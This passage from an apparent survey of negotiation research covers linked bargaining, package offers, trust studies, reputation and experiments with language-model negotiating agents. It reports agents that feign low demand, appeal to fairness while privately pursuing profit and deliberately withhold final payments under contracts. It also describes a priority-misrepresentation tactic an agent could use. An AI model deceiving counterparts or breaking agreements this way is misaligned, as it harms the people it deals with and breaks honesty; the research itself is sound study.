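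Jackson and Sonnenschein's general rule requires each side's claims to match how often each value normally occurs. In one of their examples, the seller values an object at $0 or $8 and the buyer values it at $10 or $2, with each value equally likely. The two sides would like to trade whenever the buyer values the object more, at a price halfway between their values. With one object, a seller who values it at $0 expects to gain $3 by being honest and $4.50 by claiming to value it at $8.

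With many objects, the seller has to report a value of $0 for half of them and $8 for the other half. It can lie only by swapping objects between the two groups. It would then demand a high price for an object it is eager to sell and accept a low price for one it would rather keep. Jackson and Sonnenschein proved that reporting as truthfully as the reporting rule allows is an equilibrium, and that in every equilibrium the parties' average gains approach the efficient level as the number of objects grows.

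Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) corrected one of the theorem's definitions but found the theorem sound. *A note on linked bargaining* describes a more refined version that approaches efficiency much faster.

Jackson and Sonnenschein make demanding assumptions. The issues must be independent copies of the same problem, each party's total value must be the sum of its values on the separate issues, and somebody must know how often each value occurs and make the parties' reports match those frequencies. A trading platform might do this for thousands of similar purchases, but two firms drawing up a single contract have nobody to do it. A buyer that cared equally about delivery and payment would also have to misreport how much it cared about one of them.

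When there are only a few issues, getting honest answers may require accepting some waste. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1992), in *Multidimensional Bargains and the Desirability of Ex Post Inefficiency*, found that when preferences are private, even parties who don't squabble over shares must sacrifice efficiency to get honest answers. The best workable procedure generally leads to some agreements that are off the Pareto frontier. In the budget example, the buyer is honest because a false claim leads to a deal worth 50 to each side when one worth 80 was available. If the parties expected to repair the bad deal afterwards, as in Raiffa's post-settlement settlement, the buyer would lose less by lying, so the rule would be a weaker deterrent.

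### Offering whole packages

Jackson and Sonnenschein later looked for a way to do without the budget and its enforcer. Jackson, Sonnenschein and Xing (2016), in *A Theory of Efficient Negotiations*, assumed instead that the parties know how much the best deal is worth in total but not which deal it is. In their example, Alice may sell up to four rugs to Bob. One possible set of values, in dollars, is:

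| | Rug 1 | Rug 2 | Rug 3 | Rug 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to Alice | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Value to Bob | 2 | 10 | 2 | 10 |

Each sees only their own row. Both know that each combination of values occurs once, so three rugs should change hands, for a total gain of $14. Alice doesn't know whether the third should be rug 3 or rug 4.

Alice can offer Bob a choice between rugs 1, 2 and 3 for $15 and rugs 1, 2 and 4 for $15. The first set is worth $14 to Bob and the second $22, so he takes the second and gains $7. Alice gains $7 from either set, so she can leave the choice to Bob, who knows which set is better for him.

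Selling the rugs separately would work less well. To be sure of selling rugs 1 and 2 immediately, Alice could ask no more than $2 for each, although one of them is worth $10 to Bob. She would rather ask for more and risk a delay. Jackson and colleagues proved that when the total is known, every equilibrium is efficient if the parties can make offers on any combination of items, and none is if they bargain over each item separately.

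When a contract has many independent parts, surprises tend to cancel out, so a union and an employer may have a good idea of what an agreement is worth in total without knowing how much the other side values sick days or pensions. Jackson and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why strikes are rare. Since 1990, strikes in the United States have taken up only about 20 minutes per worker per year. But this figure only counts failures to agree, so it doesn't show how much value the signed contracts left unclaimed.

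Laboratory evidence partly supports the theory. In *Negotiations with Multidimensional Uncertainty and the Efficiency of Integrated Deals*, Jackson, Sonnenschein and colleagues (2025) found that efficient trade is possible despite a lot of private information, provided people can make sufficiently varied offers. In *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2023) ran a larger set of experiments with 930 participants in Valencia. Pairs bargained over three items by exchanging price offers, without conversation. For each item, the buyer's value and the seller's cost were random numbers from 0 to 33, so on average about half of the items were worth trading.

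Some pairs knew only their own values, some also knew the total possible gain, and some knew everything. Pairs who knew their own values and the total did nearly as well as those who knew everything if they could make offers on bundles. If these pairs had to bargain item by item, knowing the total barely helped, and they reached fewer agreements than pairs who didn't know it.

Better information also led pairs to argue about shares when there was a lot to gain. Those who knew the total were more likely to insist on their terms and risk a breakdown, or to disagree about whether they had to split it equally. Many pairs also began with offers on single items and moved to bundles only later. Bochet and colleagues warn that settling the easy items first can make a good overall deal harder to reach.

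An agent can easily make package offers. The buyer's agent could list every package worth 80 points to its principal and let the supplier choose, as Alice did. The list would include *d* = 4, *p* = 4, which the supplier would pick if it had no better offer. The agent would still need to know roughly how much it could ask for. If it listed only packages worth 90, a supplier with a BATNA of 35 might accept 40 or walk away.

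### Language-model agents with a secret

Liang and Xu's experiment, in which only the buyer knew the level of demand, also shows how language-model agents handle private information. The seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and the buyer resells it for $60. Demand is either high (around 80 units) or low (around 40), and the seller considers the two equally likely. The agents have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and both get nothing if they fail.

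A deal creates about $2,160 when demand is high and $960 when it is low. A buyer with high demand might order 40 units and claim that sales are poor to get a lower price. Pretending doesn't always pay, because the buyer also gives up sales. If the two sides always split the apparent gain equally, the buyer earns about $1,080 by being honest and $720 by pretending. If the buyer gets only 13 per cent, as the theory predicts when the buyer is much less patient than the seller, honesty earns it about $280 and pretending about $360.

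Liang and Xu compared the agents with a Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side interprets the other's offers correctly and responds optimally. When the seller moves first, it makes an offer that only a high-demand buyer accepts, and a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer. The model sellers mostly failed to do this. Their first offers averaged 60.5 units, halfway between the two demand levels, which suits neither buyer. Buyers who moved first behaved as the theory predicts and effectively revealed their demand, asking for an average of 77.8 units when it was high and 41.6 when it was low.

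Liang and Xu classified the strategy behind each of the agents' turns and found that high-demand buyers pretended to be low-demand ones 13.8 per cent of the time on average. They did so least when they were impatient, which is when they have the most to gain from it in theory. The sellers' restraint may have made pretending less worthwhile. Impatient buyers got about 40 per cent of the gain, not the predicted 13 per cent, and with a 40 per cent share a successful lie would have cost them about $240.

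Leaving aside the cost of delay, the agents captured 95.4 per cent of the possible value. In equilibrium, they would capture practically all of it, because Myerson and Satterthwaite's conditions don't hold here. Only the buyer has a secret, and both sides know that a deal is worthwhile. Most of the agents' shortfall came from badly chosen contract terms, and about a quarter from failed deals. The strongest group of models captured 98.9 per cent, the middle group 96.4 and the weakest 91.0. Model strength explained more of the variation in value than any other factor in the design. But all the factors together explained only 7 per cent, so the result of a single negotiation remained hard to predict.

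A stronger model also took a larger share from a weaker one made by the same company. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, it kept about 65 per cent of the gain. When GPT-5-mini sold to GPT-5.2, it kept about 48 per cent. The pattern did not hold between companies. Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27 per cent when it sold to the strongest models from OpenAI and Google.

When Liang and Xu removed all mention of discounting from the agents' instructions, the agents created as much value as before but took 4.0 rounds instead of 3.4. When they allowed only numerical offers, the agreement rate fell by 2.5 percentage points and the value captured by 2.6. Conversation therefore helped these agents a little, as it helped people. Some agents weren't candid, though, and appealed to fairness in their messages while reasoning privately about their own profit.

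## What trust does between human negotiators

In the double-auction experiments, people who talked first did better than the theory allows, apparently because many of them told the truth when lying would have earned them more. In the usual account of how such openness raises joint value, people who trust each other share their priorities, which helps them find trades that make the agreement worth more. Psychologists have tested these steps mainly in role-played negotiations, where students or managers receive a score for every possible outcome.

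### How strong each step is

Kong, Dirks and Ferrin (2014), in *Interpersonal Trust Within Negotiations*, combined results from 38 independent samples of people negotiating in pairs. They classed negotiators' behaviour as cooperative (such as sharing priorities, exploring options and building a relationship) or competitive (such as making extreme offers and withholding information). They then calculated average correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and are 0 when two things are unrelated.

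| Relationship | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Trust and cooperative behaviour | 0.32 |
| Trust and competitive behaviour | −0.30 |
| Cooperative behaviour and joint value | 0.16 |
| Competitive behaviour and joint value | −0.23 |
| Trust and joint value | 0.26 |
| Trust and the trusting person's own result | 0.10 |

Pairs with more trust tend to reach higher joint value, but the correlation is 0.26, so trust accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation. The weak point in the usual account is the step from cooperative behaviour to joint value, where cooperative behaviour accounts for under 3 per cent of the variation. But cooperative behaviour is a broad category that includes acts such as paying a compliment, which reveal no possible trades.

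Kong and colleagues also estimated how strongly each kind of behaviour is linked to joint value when the other is held constant. The link was 0.11 for cooperative behaviour and −0.20 for competitive behaviour. Multiplying these figures by trust's links with the same behaviours (0.32 and −0.30) gives about 0.04 through cooperation and 0.06 through less competition. So trust seems to help at least as much by making people drop extreme demands and pressure as by making them share information.

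Together, the two routes account for only about 0.10 of the 0.26. Some of the rest may come from the deal's effect on trust. One study in the sample asked people afterwards how much they had trusted the other side during the negotiation, and someone who has just got a good deal will probably report more trust.

Trust matters more when negotiators have more chances to trade concessions across issues, which is called logrolling. Kong and colleagues estimated that the correlation between trust and joint value rises from 0.09 when none of the issues allow logrolling to 0.39 when all of them do. Trust also matters more when it is mutual. The correlation was 0.37 in the four samples that measured trust shared by the pair and 0.20 in the 15 that measured one person's trust.

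The trusting person gains much less from trust than the pair does. Negotiators who behave cooperatively get slightly worse results for themselves on average (a correlation of −0.18), while those who behave competitively get slightly better ones (0.17). The first figure comes from only four samples and the second from only two, but both fit what we would expect from the negotiator's dilemma.

### Trading without much trust

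To test whether trust causes better deals, which correlations can't settle, Yao, Brett and colleagues (2021) manipulated how much negotiators trusted each other in *Multi-issue offers strategy and joint gains in negotiations*. They paired 138 first-year students in China who had filled in a questionnaire two weeks earlier. Before negotiating, each student read an invented assessment of their partner's answers. In some pairs, both students read that their partner had answered honestly and was trustworthy. In the other pairs, both read that their partner had exaggerated some answers, so it was unclear how trustworthy they were. The students then had 15 minutes to settle three issues over an audio link.

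Joint value averaged 4.66 in the high-trust pairs and 4.65 in the low-trust pairs. The assessments had shifted trust only modestly, from 2.92 to 3.36 on the researchers' scale, and the low-trust students were unsure of their partners rather than convinced they were dishonest. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about negotiations between people who actively distrust each other.

Yao and colleagues found that trust helped in some ways, but low-trust pairs made up the difference by making more package offers, which raised joint value. A package offer covers at least two issues.

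Package offers carry information about priorities even if nobody states them, and software that models a negotiating partner relies on this information. People may not need to work out the other side's priorities at all. Yao and colleagues trace this idea to research from the 1970s and 1980s by Dean Pruitt, who saw negotiators try several packages that gave them the same profit before they accepted less. Some reached high joint value this way without understanding the other side's priorities, much as the trade-off agents of Faratin and colleagues do.

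In another of Yao and colleagues' studies, 96 senior managers in China negotiated over a cartoon that a film company was selling to a television station. Price was purely distributive, but the managers could trade concessions on financing for concessions on the number of broadcasts, and the two sides had compatible interests on a second cartoon. The pairs reached an average joint value of $3.78 million out of a possible $5.08 million. Managers who trusted people less made somewhat more package offers.

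Those package offers correlated with higher joint value only if they traded financing against broadcasts. The correlation was 0.37 for packages that made this trade and 0.16 (not statistically significant) for packages that didn't. Successful pairs tended to start with self-interested packages and turn to trades towards the end. The share of the conversation devoted to questions and answers about interests and priorities had almost no correlation with joint value (0.04), but this measure doesn't distinguish useful answers from empty ones.

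Older research is consistent with this. Yao and colleagues combined 42 samples with 1,728 pairs of negotiators and found that joint value had a correlation of 0.31 with package offers and −0.23 with offers on one issue at a time.

Talking about priorities helped the students who had reason to trust their partners, but it had no significant effect among the others. Trust may therefore matter to the listener as well as the speaker, since a buyer who suspects a bluff learns little from a seller who says "payment matters most to us."

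### Goodwill and giving way too soon

Trusting someone is different from wanting them to do well. De Dreu, Weingart and Kwon's *Influence of social motives on integrative negotiation* (2000) combined 28 studies comparing negotiators who cared about both sides' results with negotiators who cared only about their own. The first group argued less, did more problem-solving and reached higher joint value, but only when they were also reluctant to concede or their reluctance was unknown.

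The delivery and payment example shows why. A considerate buyer and supplier who dislike haggling can settle at *d* = 2, *p* = 2, where each has 50 points and neither feels cheated. If each insists on at least 70, only *d* = 4, *p* = 4 works among the 25 packages in the table. They have to look for that package because neither will accept less, and goodwill keeps them from trying to reach 70 at each other's expense.

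Close relationships can make this search less likely. Fry, Firestone and Williams found in 1983 that dating couples reached less integrative agreements than pairs of strangers. One plausible reason is that partners give way to avoid a quarrel. Jared Curhan and colleagues similarly suggested in 2008 that people anxious to protect a relationship may concede before they have learned what they could trade.

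Friendship within a negotiating team doesn't necessarily help either. Thompson, Peterson and Brodt (1996), in *Team negotiation*, found that joint profit was higher when at least one party was a team instead of a single person. Teams exchanged more information, judged the other side's interests more accurately and found more trades. But teams of friends judged less accurately than teams of non-friends and reached fewer integrative agreements. Perhaps friends are slower to question each other's assumptions.

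These results are consistent with the finding that trust and joint value go together. Trust makes it less risky for negotiators to say what they want, but a couple who would each give up anything to avoid conflict may still never do so.

### Missing a trade without any deceit

Two honest negotiators can still miss a good deal because each misjudges what the other wants. In two studies reported in *Social perception in negotiation*, Thompson and Hastie (1990) compared negotiators' judgments of the other side's interests with the outcomes they reached. Most people began by expecting those interests to be completely opposed to their own. In a companion paper, *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation*, they found the same assumption whether people gave numerical estimates, filled in rating scales or thought aloud.

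Many people corrected themselves as they negotiated, mostly within the first few minutes. Those who learned about the other side's interests early earned more than those who learned late. This suggests that the opening minutes are a good time to ask about priorities, though better negotiators may simply learn faster and earn more.

Thompson and Hastie distinguished two errors. Negotiators make a fixed-sum error when they assume that the other side cares about each issue as much as they do, so they can miss the chance to logroll. They make an incompatibility error when they assume that the other side wants the opposite on an issue where both want the same thing. The two errors appear unrelated, so correcting one may not correct the other.

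An incompatibility error can spoil a deal even when neither side lies. For example, a buyer and a supplier are choosing between two depots, and the northern one is closer for both. The buyer assumes that the supplier prefers the southern depot and offers it as a concession in return for faster delivery. The supplier takes the offer as a sign that the buyer wants the southern depot and agrees, so both end up with a longer drive.

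Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, reviewed 32 experiments on lose-lose agreements, in which both sides settle for something worse than another option they could easily have had. They concluded that such agreements are pervasive. They also found that people sometimes accept the worse outcome even when they realise their interests are compatible, so correcting a mistaken belief that their interests conflict is not always enough.

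Negotiators seem to miss compatible interests partly because they have a stake in the result. In Thompson's *They saw a negotiation*, neutral observers were more likely to spot these interests than the negotiators were. In two further experiments, greater involvement made observers who sided with one party less accurate and neutral observers more accurate. These results are a point in favour of using a neutral analyst, as in Raiffa's post-settlement settlement.

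Most of these experiments are also easier than real negotiations because they give people exact scores for every outcome. In *Playing it safe*, Schauer, Majer and colleagues (2026) examined two large bodies of negotiation research, one containing 581 experiments on integrative negotiation, and found only four studies of how uncertain outcomes affect logrolling. They then ran three experiments with 502 people. In an uncertain version of a task, an outcome might be a 70 per cent chance of $20 instead of a certain $14, which has the same average value.

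When outcomes were uncertain, people's agreements were less integrative and more often middle-ground compromises. This happened at different levels of risk, and even when no trade could have reduced the uncertainty. A firm that doesn't know exactly what a week's delay will cost may therefore do worse than the laboratory results suggest, however much it trusts its supplier.

### How people build trust

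Researchers have studied the effects of trust more systematically than its causes. *What are the determinants of interpersonal trust in dyadic negotiations?* (Lu, Kong and colleagues, 2017) still described the research on what creates trust as fragmented. The evidence for the methods negotiators use to build trust is uneven.

One approach is to disclose a little and wait for the other side to do the same. The buyer might say that delivery matters more to it than payment, without giving any figures or mentioning its BATNA. If the supplier replies that payment matters more, they have found a possible trade. If the supplier insists that everything matters, the buyer can stop disclosing.

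*Social Motives in Negotiation* indirectly supports this method. It describes a simulated employment negotiation in which each pair had two people who were cooperative by disposition, two who were self-interested, or one of each. In all three kinds of pair, negotiators who shared more information about their priorities and argued less tended to reach deals with higher joint value, and returning the other side's cooperation was critical. The negotiators chose their own tactics, so the experiment doesn't prove that the tactics caused the better deals.

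Direct questions about priorities serve the same purpose, as does following up on something the other side has let slip. Schauer and colleagues quote a participant who said they couldn't make a profit unless one issue went their way. The other negotiator offered to give way on that issue in return for their own choice on another. In a second conversation, the negotiators went through one issue option by option until they were near the middle, without asking how much it mattered.

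A negotiator who doesn't want to answer questions can offer several packages at once. The buyer could propose both *d* = 2, *p* = 0 and *d* = 3, *p* = 4, which are each worth 60 points to it. They are worth 10 and 85 points to the supplier, so the supplier's choice shows that it will speed up delivery to get paid earlier. The evidence for using packages is fairly good, but the evidence for offering several at once is weaker. Yao and colleagues report that in experiments Leonardelli and others published in 2019, opening with several packages pulled the final deal more strongly towards the opening terms than opening with one did. The effects on joint value were mixed.

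The success of Valley and colleagues' face-to-face pairs is some experimental evidence that rapport helps too. But people who meet in person can also explain themselves faster and watch each other's reactions, so those results don't isolate the effect of rapport.

It may also matter which qualities negotiators trust in each other. Kong and colleagues compared studies that measured only whether negotiators thought their counterpart honest and fair with studies that used a broader measure, which could also reflect confidence in the counterpart's ability and goodwill. The narrower measure had a stronger negative correlation with competitive behaviour (−0.41, against −0.14), while the broader one had a stronger positive correlation with cooperative behaviour (0.42, against 0.17). A buyer might therefore make fewer threats to a supplier with a spotless record for honesty but still share little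 about its own plans. The two measures had about the same correlation with joint value.

### How negotiators feel afterwards

Point scores leave out much of what people want from a negotiation. In *What do people value when they negotiate?*, Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu (2006) asked students, members of the public and professional negotiators what mattered to them and found 20 kinds of answer. Negotiation theorists then sorted these into four groups: feelings about the result, about oneself, about the process and about the relationship. The researchers call the four together subjective value and measure it with a questionnaire.

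Subjective value predicts how later negotiations go. In *The objective value of subjective value*, Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft (2010) had people negotiate in two rounds. Those who felt better after the first round got better results in the second, both for themselves and jointly with their counterpart, even after the researchers controlled for first-round economic results. They were also keener to negotiate with the same person again. Economic results in the first round were not associated with wanting to negotiate together again.

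A negotiator can therefore do well in one negotiation and be worse off in later ones. In *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues (2025) combined 374 effects from 90 studies. Ambitious first offers improved the result for the person making them by 1.14 standard deviations, a large effect. They also led to more failed negotiations and lowered the recipient's subjective value by 0.40 standard deviations. That trade-off may be worthwhile in a single sale to a stranger, but it looks worse for a firm that needs the same supplier next year.

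People's feelings are also linked to how they see a computer as a future partner. Uluköy (2026), in *Behavioral and Context Effects in Online Negotiations*, analysed transcripts of 266 people negotiating with a standardised computer agent. Positive emotion was the best predictor of satisfaction and willingness to enter a long-term relationship with the agent. The analysis can't separate cause from effect, since people who liked how the talks were going had more reason to be pleasant.

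Negotiators' satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a deal was efficient. In Kong and colleagues' data, satisfaction correlated at 0.48 with trust and 0.35 with the person's own result, but only 0.06 with joint value.

If a buyer and a supplier trust each other, meet in the middle on both issues and part as friends, they will probably find next year's contract easier to negotiate than a pair who fought. Their trust gives them a reason to speak openly, believe each other and come back. But each got 30 points fewer than they could have, and they couldn't tell that from how they feel. To find those points, one of them would have to ask what early payment was worth to the other, or refuse to settle for 50 points.

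## Repeated dealing, reputation and promises a contract cannot cover

A buyer and a supplier who will meet again next year have more to lose from a lie than two strangers do. In the delivery and payment example, a party that overstates its priorities to an honest partner gets 90 points instead of 80, and if both exaggerate, each gets 50. Over several years, a party that lies to gain the extra 10 points could lose 30 points a year because cooperation breaks down.

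### When a future makes honesty pay

Suppose the two sides negotiate the same contract every year and tell the truth until one catches the other lying, after which both exaggerate every year. How well this threat deters lying depends on the discount factor δ, the value today of a point received next year, reduced to allow for the chance that the two never deal again. A buyer that values next year's points at 95 per cent of this year's, and sees a 60 per cent chance of another deal, has a δ of 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57.

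Honesty brings 80 points a year, worth 80/(1 − δ) in total. A lie brings 90 points this year and 50 in every later year, worth 90 + 50δ/(1 − δ). Honesty is at least as good when

δ ≥ (90 − 80) / (90 − 50) = 0.25

Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, prove the general version for parties who have signed a contract and may break it. The numerator of the fraction is what a party gains by cheating instead of cooperating, and the denominator is the difference between its payoff from cheating an honest partner and its payoff when both cheat.

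A threshold of 0.25 is low: a buyer that doesn't mind waiting needs only a one-in-four chance of another deal to have a reason to be honest. But the supplier's threat has to be believable. Threatening never to trade with a liar again would lower the threshold to 0.18, because each side would be left with its BATNA of 35. This threat is less believable than a threat to exaggerate in return, though, because a supplier that stopped trading would give up 15 points a year, since even two exaggerators get 50 each.

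The relationship must also have no known end. If both sides know which deal will be their last, neither has a reason to be honest in it. Honesty in the second-to-last deal then can't secure honesty in the last, so neither side has a reason to be honest there either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier deal.

So far, the liar has always been caught before the next deal. Suppose instead that the other side discovers a lie with probability *m*, and otherwise never finds out. Lying still gains 10 points now, but the loss of 30 points a year follows only with probability *m*. Honesty pays when

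10 ≤ *m* × 30 × δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 1/(1 + 3*m*)

| Chance of discovery | Lowest δ at which honesty pays |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.77 |
| 1% | 0.97 |

The buyer with a δ of 0.57 would stay honest if half of all lies were discovered, but not if only a tenth were.

Reputation helps because when one partner discovers a lie, the others punish it too. Suppose the buyer deals with five suppliers, each with a 10 per cent chance of discovering a lie told to it, and all five stop cooperating if any one of them does. A buyer that lies to all five at once has a 41 per cent chance of being caught, and the threshold falls from 0.77 to 0.45. These figures assume that nobody mistakes an honest partner for a liar. In practice, a false accusation could also end a good relationship.

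### Why false priorities are hard to discover

A supplier can see whether a payment arrived late, but not how much the buyer minded paying early. So *m* is probably small when the buyer lies about how much they minded, which is the lie that the negotiator's dilemma rewards.

Gratch, Nazari and Johnson (2016), in *The Misrepresentation Game*, worked out how a negotiator could tell such lies and still seem fair. In their example, a man and a woman are dividing three apples and three oranges. Each piece of fruit is worth $5 to him, while she wants only the apples, which are worth $10 each to her. If both are honest, she can take two apples and leave him the rest, which gives each of them $20. If she says she likes all the fruit equally, he will think half of it is a fair share. She then takes the three apples, worth $30 to her, and he gets the oranges, worth $15 to him, with no way of finding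 out later that he missed anything.

The general way to lie about priorities is to claim the same ones as the other side. Gratch and colleagues compared this lie with honesty for all 14,400 combinations of two negotiators' rankings of five issues. A liar who already knew the other side's ranking never did worse than an honest negotiator, provided the other side believed the claim and wanted an even split. When the liar first had to learn the ranking by asking questions, honesty sometimes did better.

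The lie fits easily into the step-by-step disclosure that negotiators use to build trust. An agent can ask whether someone prefers apples to oranges, hear yes, and offer a false disclosure in return by saying that it does too.

Gratch and colleagues tested whether people fall for this by having 75 people read a conversation with an imaginary partner, who then made them all the same offer. When the partner had falsely claimed to share their priorities, 88 per cent accepted. Only 58 per cent accepted when the partner had been honest, which let them see that it was keeping most of the gain, and 56 per cent when it had disclosed nothing. Readers thought the liar's offer was fairer than the honest partner's, and they trusted the two about equally. An honest partner who offered an even split would presumably have done better.

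Gratch and colleagues suggest that the man could test her by proposing the reverse deal, in which he takes the apples and she takes the oranges. If she really likes all fruit equally, she shouldn't mind. But the test only helps someone who is already suspicious, and she could make an excuse to refuse.

### Promises outside the contract

Firms also rely on each other for things they never put in writing. The legal scholar Stewart Macaulay (1963), in *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, found that businesspeople often plan their agreements incompletely and seldom use the law to settle disputes. Klein (2013), in *ContractsProf Blog Symposium on Stuart Macaulay*, describes the article as the foundation of modern work on relational contracts, which are understandings people keep because they want to go on dealing with each other, not because a court would enforce them. He quotes the economist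 Oliver Williamson, who read Macaulay as showing that firms resolve disputes and ambiguities more often by "private ordering" than in court.

Some promises are hard to enforce because nobody can define them precisely. For example, a supplier might promise to do its best for the buyer in an emergency. A contract would have to define "emergency", and a judge would have to decide whether the supplier had done its best.

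Economists have worked out when such a promise is credible:

cost of keeping the promise ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × what the relationship adds each period

The relationship's contribution is how much more the party gets than it would if cooperation ended. Multiplying a yearly gain that starts next year by δ/(1 − δ) gives its value today. The threshold for honesty is the special case in which a party gives up 10 points by being honest and the relationship adds 30 points a year.

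Suppose an emergency would cost the supplier $20,000 in overtime, and trading with this buyer earns it $5,000 a year more than its best alternative. If δ is 0.9, the factor is 9 and continuing the relationship is worth $45,000, so the supplier will work the overtime. If δ is 0.75, the factor is 3 and continuing is worth $15,000, so the supplier will break its promise. A buyer that can work this out won't rely on the promise.

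Better software could weaken such promises. If agents help the supplier find other customers quickly, dealing with this buyer might add only $2,000 a year. Even at a δ of 0.9, that supports promises costing up to $18,000, which is too little to cover the emergency. The supplier gains from better alternatives, but the buyer loses a form of insurance that was never in the contract.

### Trading favours over time

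Repeated dealing also allows trades that aren't possible in a single meeting. Suppose two neighbours both want the electricity stored in a shared battery. On any one evening, whatever one gets the other loses. But if one needs it tonight and the other needs it tomorrow, the two evenings become separate issues that they prioritise differently, and each can give way on the evening that matters less to them. Baarslag and colleagues use neighbourhood energy and self-driving cars that give way to each other as examples of how time can turn a distributive negotiation into an integrative one.

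Business schools teach a version of this called favours and ledgers, in which a negotiator asks for an unfair deal now, promises to return the favour, and keeps track of who owes what. Mell, Lucas and Gratch (2015), in *An Effective Conversation Tactic for Creating Value over Repeated Negotiations*, tested it with people who knew they were dealing with a computer agent. In the first four rounds, the agent made an offer that the person could accept or refuse. The scores in the first two rounds were:

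| | Person's points | Agent's points |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1, no deal | 2 | 8 |
| Round 1, person does a favour | 1 | 32 |
| Round 2, no deal | 8 | 2 |
| Round 2, agent returns the favour | 32 | 1 |

Someone who considered only the first round would refuse, because accepting costs a point. Over both rounds, each side gets 10 points if both refuse, and 33 if one does a favour and the other returns it. The third and fourth rounds repeated the pattern.

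Some agents called their first offer a favour and said they would "really owe you one", while others made the same offer in neutral language. People who accepted the offer were much more likely to complete the next exchange of favours if the agent had called it a favour. If the agent promised to repay them and then didn't, they became less likely to accept its next offer, by more than the poor quality of its offers could explain. People can therefore penalise a machine for breaking a promise, at least in a short game with little at stake, where points bought tickets in a draw for $10 gift cards.

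In a fifth round, the person made an offer and the agent accepted it, whatever it was. People who had heard talk of favours proposed deals with a joint value of 25.0 points out of a possible 32, compared with 22.2 for the others. This happened even when the agent had broken its promises, perhaps because talk of favours had led people to look for trades. But agents that had made some generous offers earlier got more points in this round than those that had made none.

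These exchanges get harder outside a game with a fixed schedule. Baarslag and colleagues point out that a household often doesn't know what it will need later, so it can't easily say which favour it wants in return. The neighbours could use tokens, but someone would have to decide how many each household starts with, what happens when a household runs out, and how to prevent unpaid debts. Paying in money requires a price for each favour and may not suit arrangements that depend partly on goodwill. And since priorities are private, a household can ask for credit for a "favour" that suited it anyway.

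### Agents that have a contract to keep

Checking whether someone delivered or paid is easier than checking whether they told the truth about their priorities. Sajja and colleagues tested whether agents keep promises to deliver and pay. Agents for a customer and a caterer used ordinary language to negotiate a contract for pizza, pasta and soup. Each contract then ran for 11 weeks, alternating between payments and deliveries. In the harder versions, ingredient prices varied, stock spoiled, and some of the caterer's orders arrived short. The models were Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol.

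The agents reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations (98.1 per cent), but only 84.9 per cent of the contracts left both sides better off than no deal. Uncertainty caused most of the failures to benefit both sides. In the four versions with little or no uncertainty, all nine pairings of models reached contracts that, on average, benefited both sides. Seven pairings did so in one of the two most uncertain versions, and only three did in the other.

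People often handle uncertainty by writing into a contract what should happen if something goes wrong. For example, the caterer could agree to make up a shortfall the following week, or to send two portions of pasta in place of a missing pizza. The agents didn't add such terms unless Sajja and colleagues told them to, and even then the terms did little to make the contracts easier to keep.

A program using the kind of time-based concession rule that Faratin and colleagues described in 1998 found contracts that benefited both sides even in the most uncertain conditions. The comparison favors the program, because it uses the program's best contracts from many runs but each pairing's average over three runs. Still, neither side had to reveal its private information to the other, so secrecy alone can't explain the agents' worst deals.

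Sajja and colleagues then gave the models 180 ready-made contracts to carry out. One counterpart was a program that kept its side of the contract as long as the model did. Depending on the model and its role, the models broke their contracts with this program in 16 to 90 per cent of games. GPT-5.6 Sol did so most often as a customer, typically by withholding the last payment once all the food had arrived. It ended with an average of $366, compared with $344 for a customer program that honoured its contracts. The models broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones. In a preliminary analysis of their reasoning, 94 per cent of customers' breaches and 56 per cent of suppliers' were deliberate.

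These agents were told to get the best result for themselves and had no future deals to protect. A selfish player who knows a deal is the last one would also keep the final payment. When Sajja and colleagues forbade the agents to break a contract first, or told them they would deal with the other side repeatedly, breaches fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent.

Even a fairly small stake in the future should make payment worthwhile. A customer that never trades keeps its $200 budget. Putting that figure and the two averages into the formula gives a threshold of (366 − 344)/(366 − 200), or about 0.13. The threshold would be higher if the customer had a more profitable way to cheat.

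Customers that received both instructions earned about as much as the honest program, but suppliers that received them earned substantially less. By behaving better, the suppliers therefore lost more than the proceeds of cheating, which suggests that they were also worse than the program at managing stock and deliveries under a contract they meant to keep.

### Agents that remember each other

Agents that are told they will deal with someone again still have no history with that party. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, gave agents a limited history. In their framework, TASMAN, the same five parties, including a company, a privacy group and a couriers' guild, negotiate a series of 20 projects. Each project has five issues with four options each, which makes 1,024 possible packages. A package needs four of the five votes to pass. One party secretly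 wants every negotiation to fail, but the four honest parties can always outvote it, because each project has at least seven packages that meet all their reservation values.

After each project, every agent gives each of the others a trust score from 0 to 1. Only these scores carry over to the next project. In one of the three scoring methods, the agent counts good and bad behaviour and a formula does the rest. Leaving aside adjustments that give old evidence less weight, the formula is

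trust = (good observations + 1) / (all observations + 2)

With no evidence, the score is 0.5. After eight good observations and two bad ones, it is 0.75.

Sarker and colleagues concentrated on two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. The honest agents soon identified the saboteur. By the fifth project, 82.5 to 100 per cent of their assessments in the main set of negotiations gave it the lowest score. But having the scores didn't significantly increase the number of agreements.

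Most failures were near misses in which one honest agent, holding out for more, voted with the saboteur against a package that every honest party could have accepted. The holdout usually knew who the saboteur was, but almost never worked out that its own vote would decide the result because the saboteur was certain to vote no.

Guidance on how to use the scores helped Grok. In a second set of negotiations, with fewer hard bargainers, its agreement rate rose from 45.5 per cent without trust scores to 68.5 per cent with scores and guidance. The same guidance with random scores, or with every score fixed at 0.5, produced no significant improvement, so the information about the saboteur mattered. When Sarker and colleagues gave guided Grok agents the scores that unguided agents had formed, agreement rose by an average of 25.0 percentage points over the unguided agents. It rose by 25.8 points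 when the guided agents formed their own scores, so almost all of the benefit came from using the scores better. Gemini's scores were more accurate than Grok's, but it gained less from them and had no significant gain in the main set.

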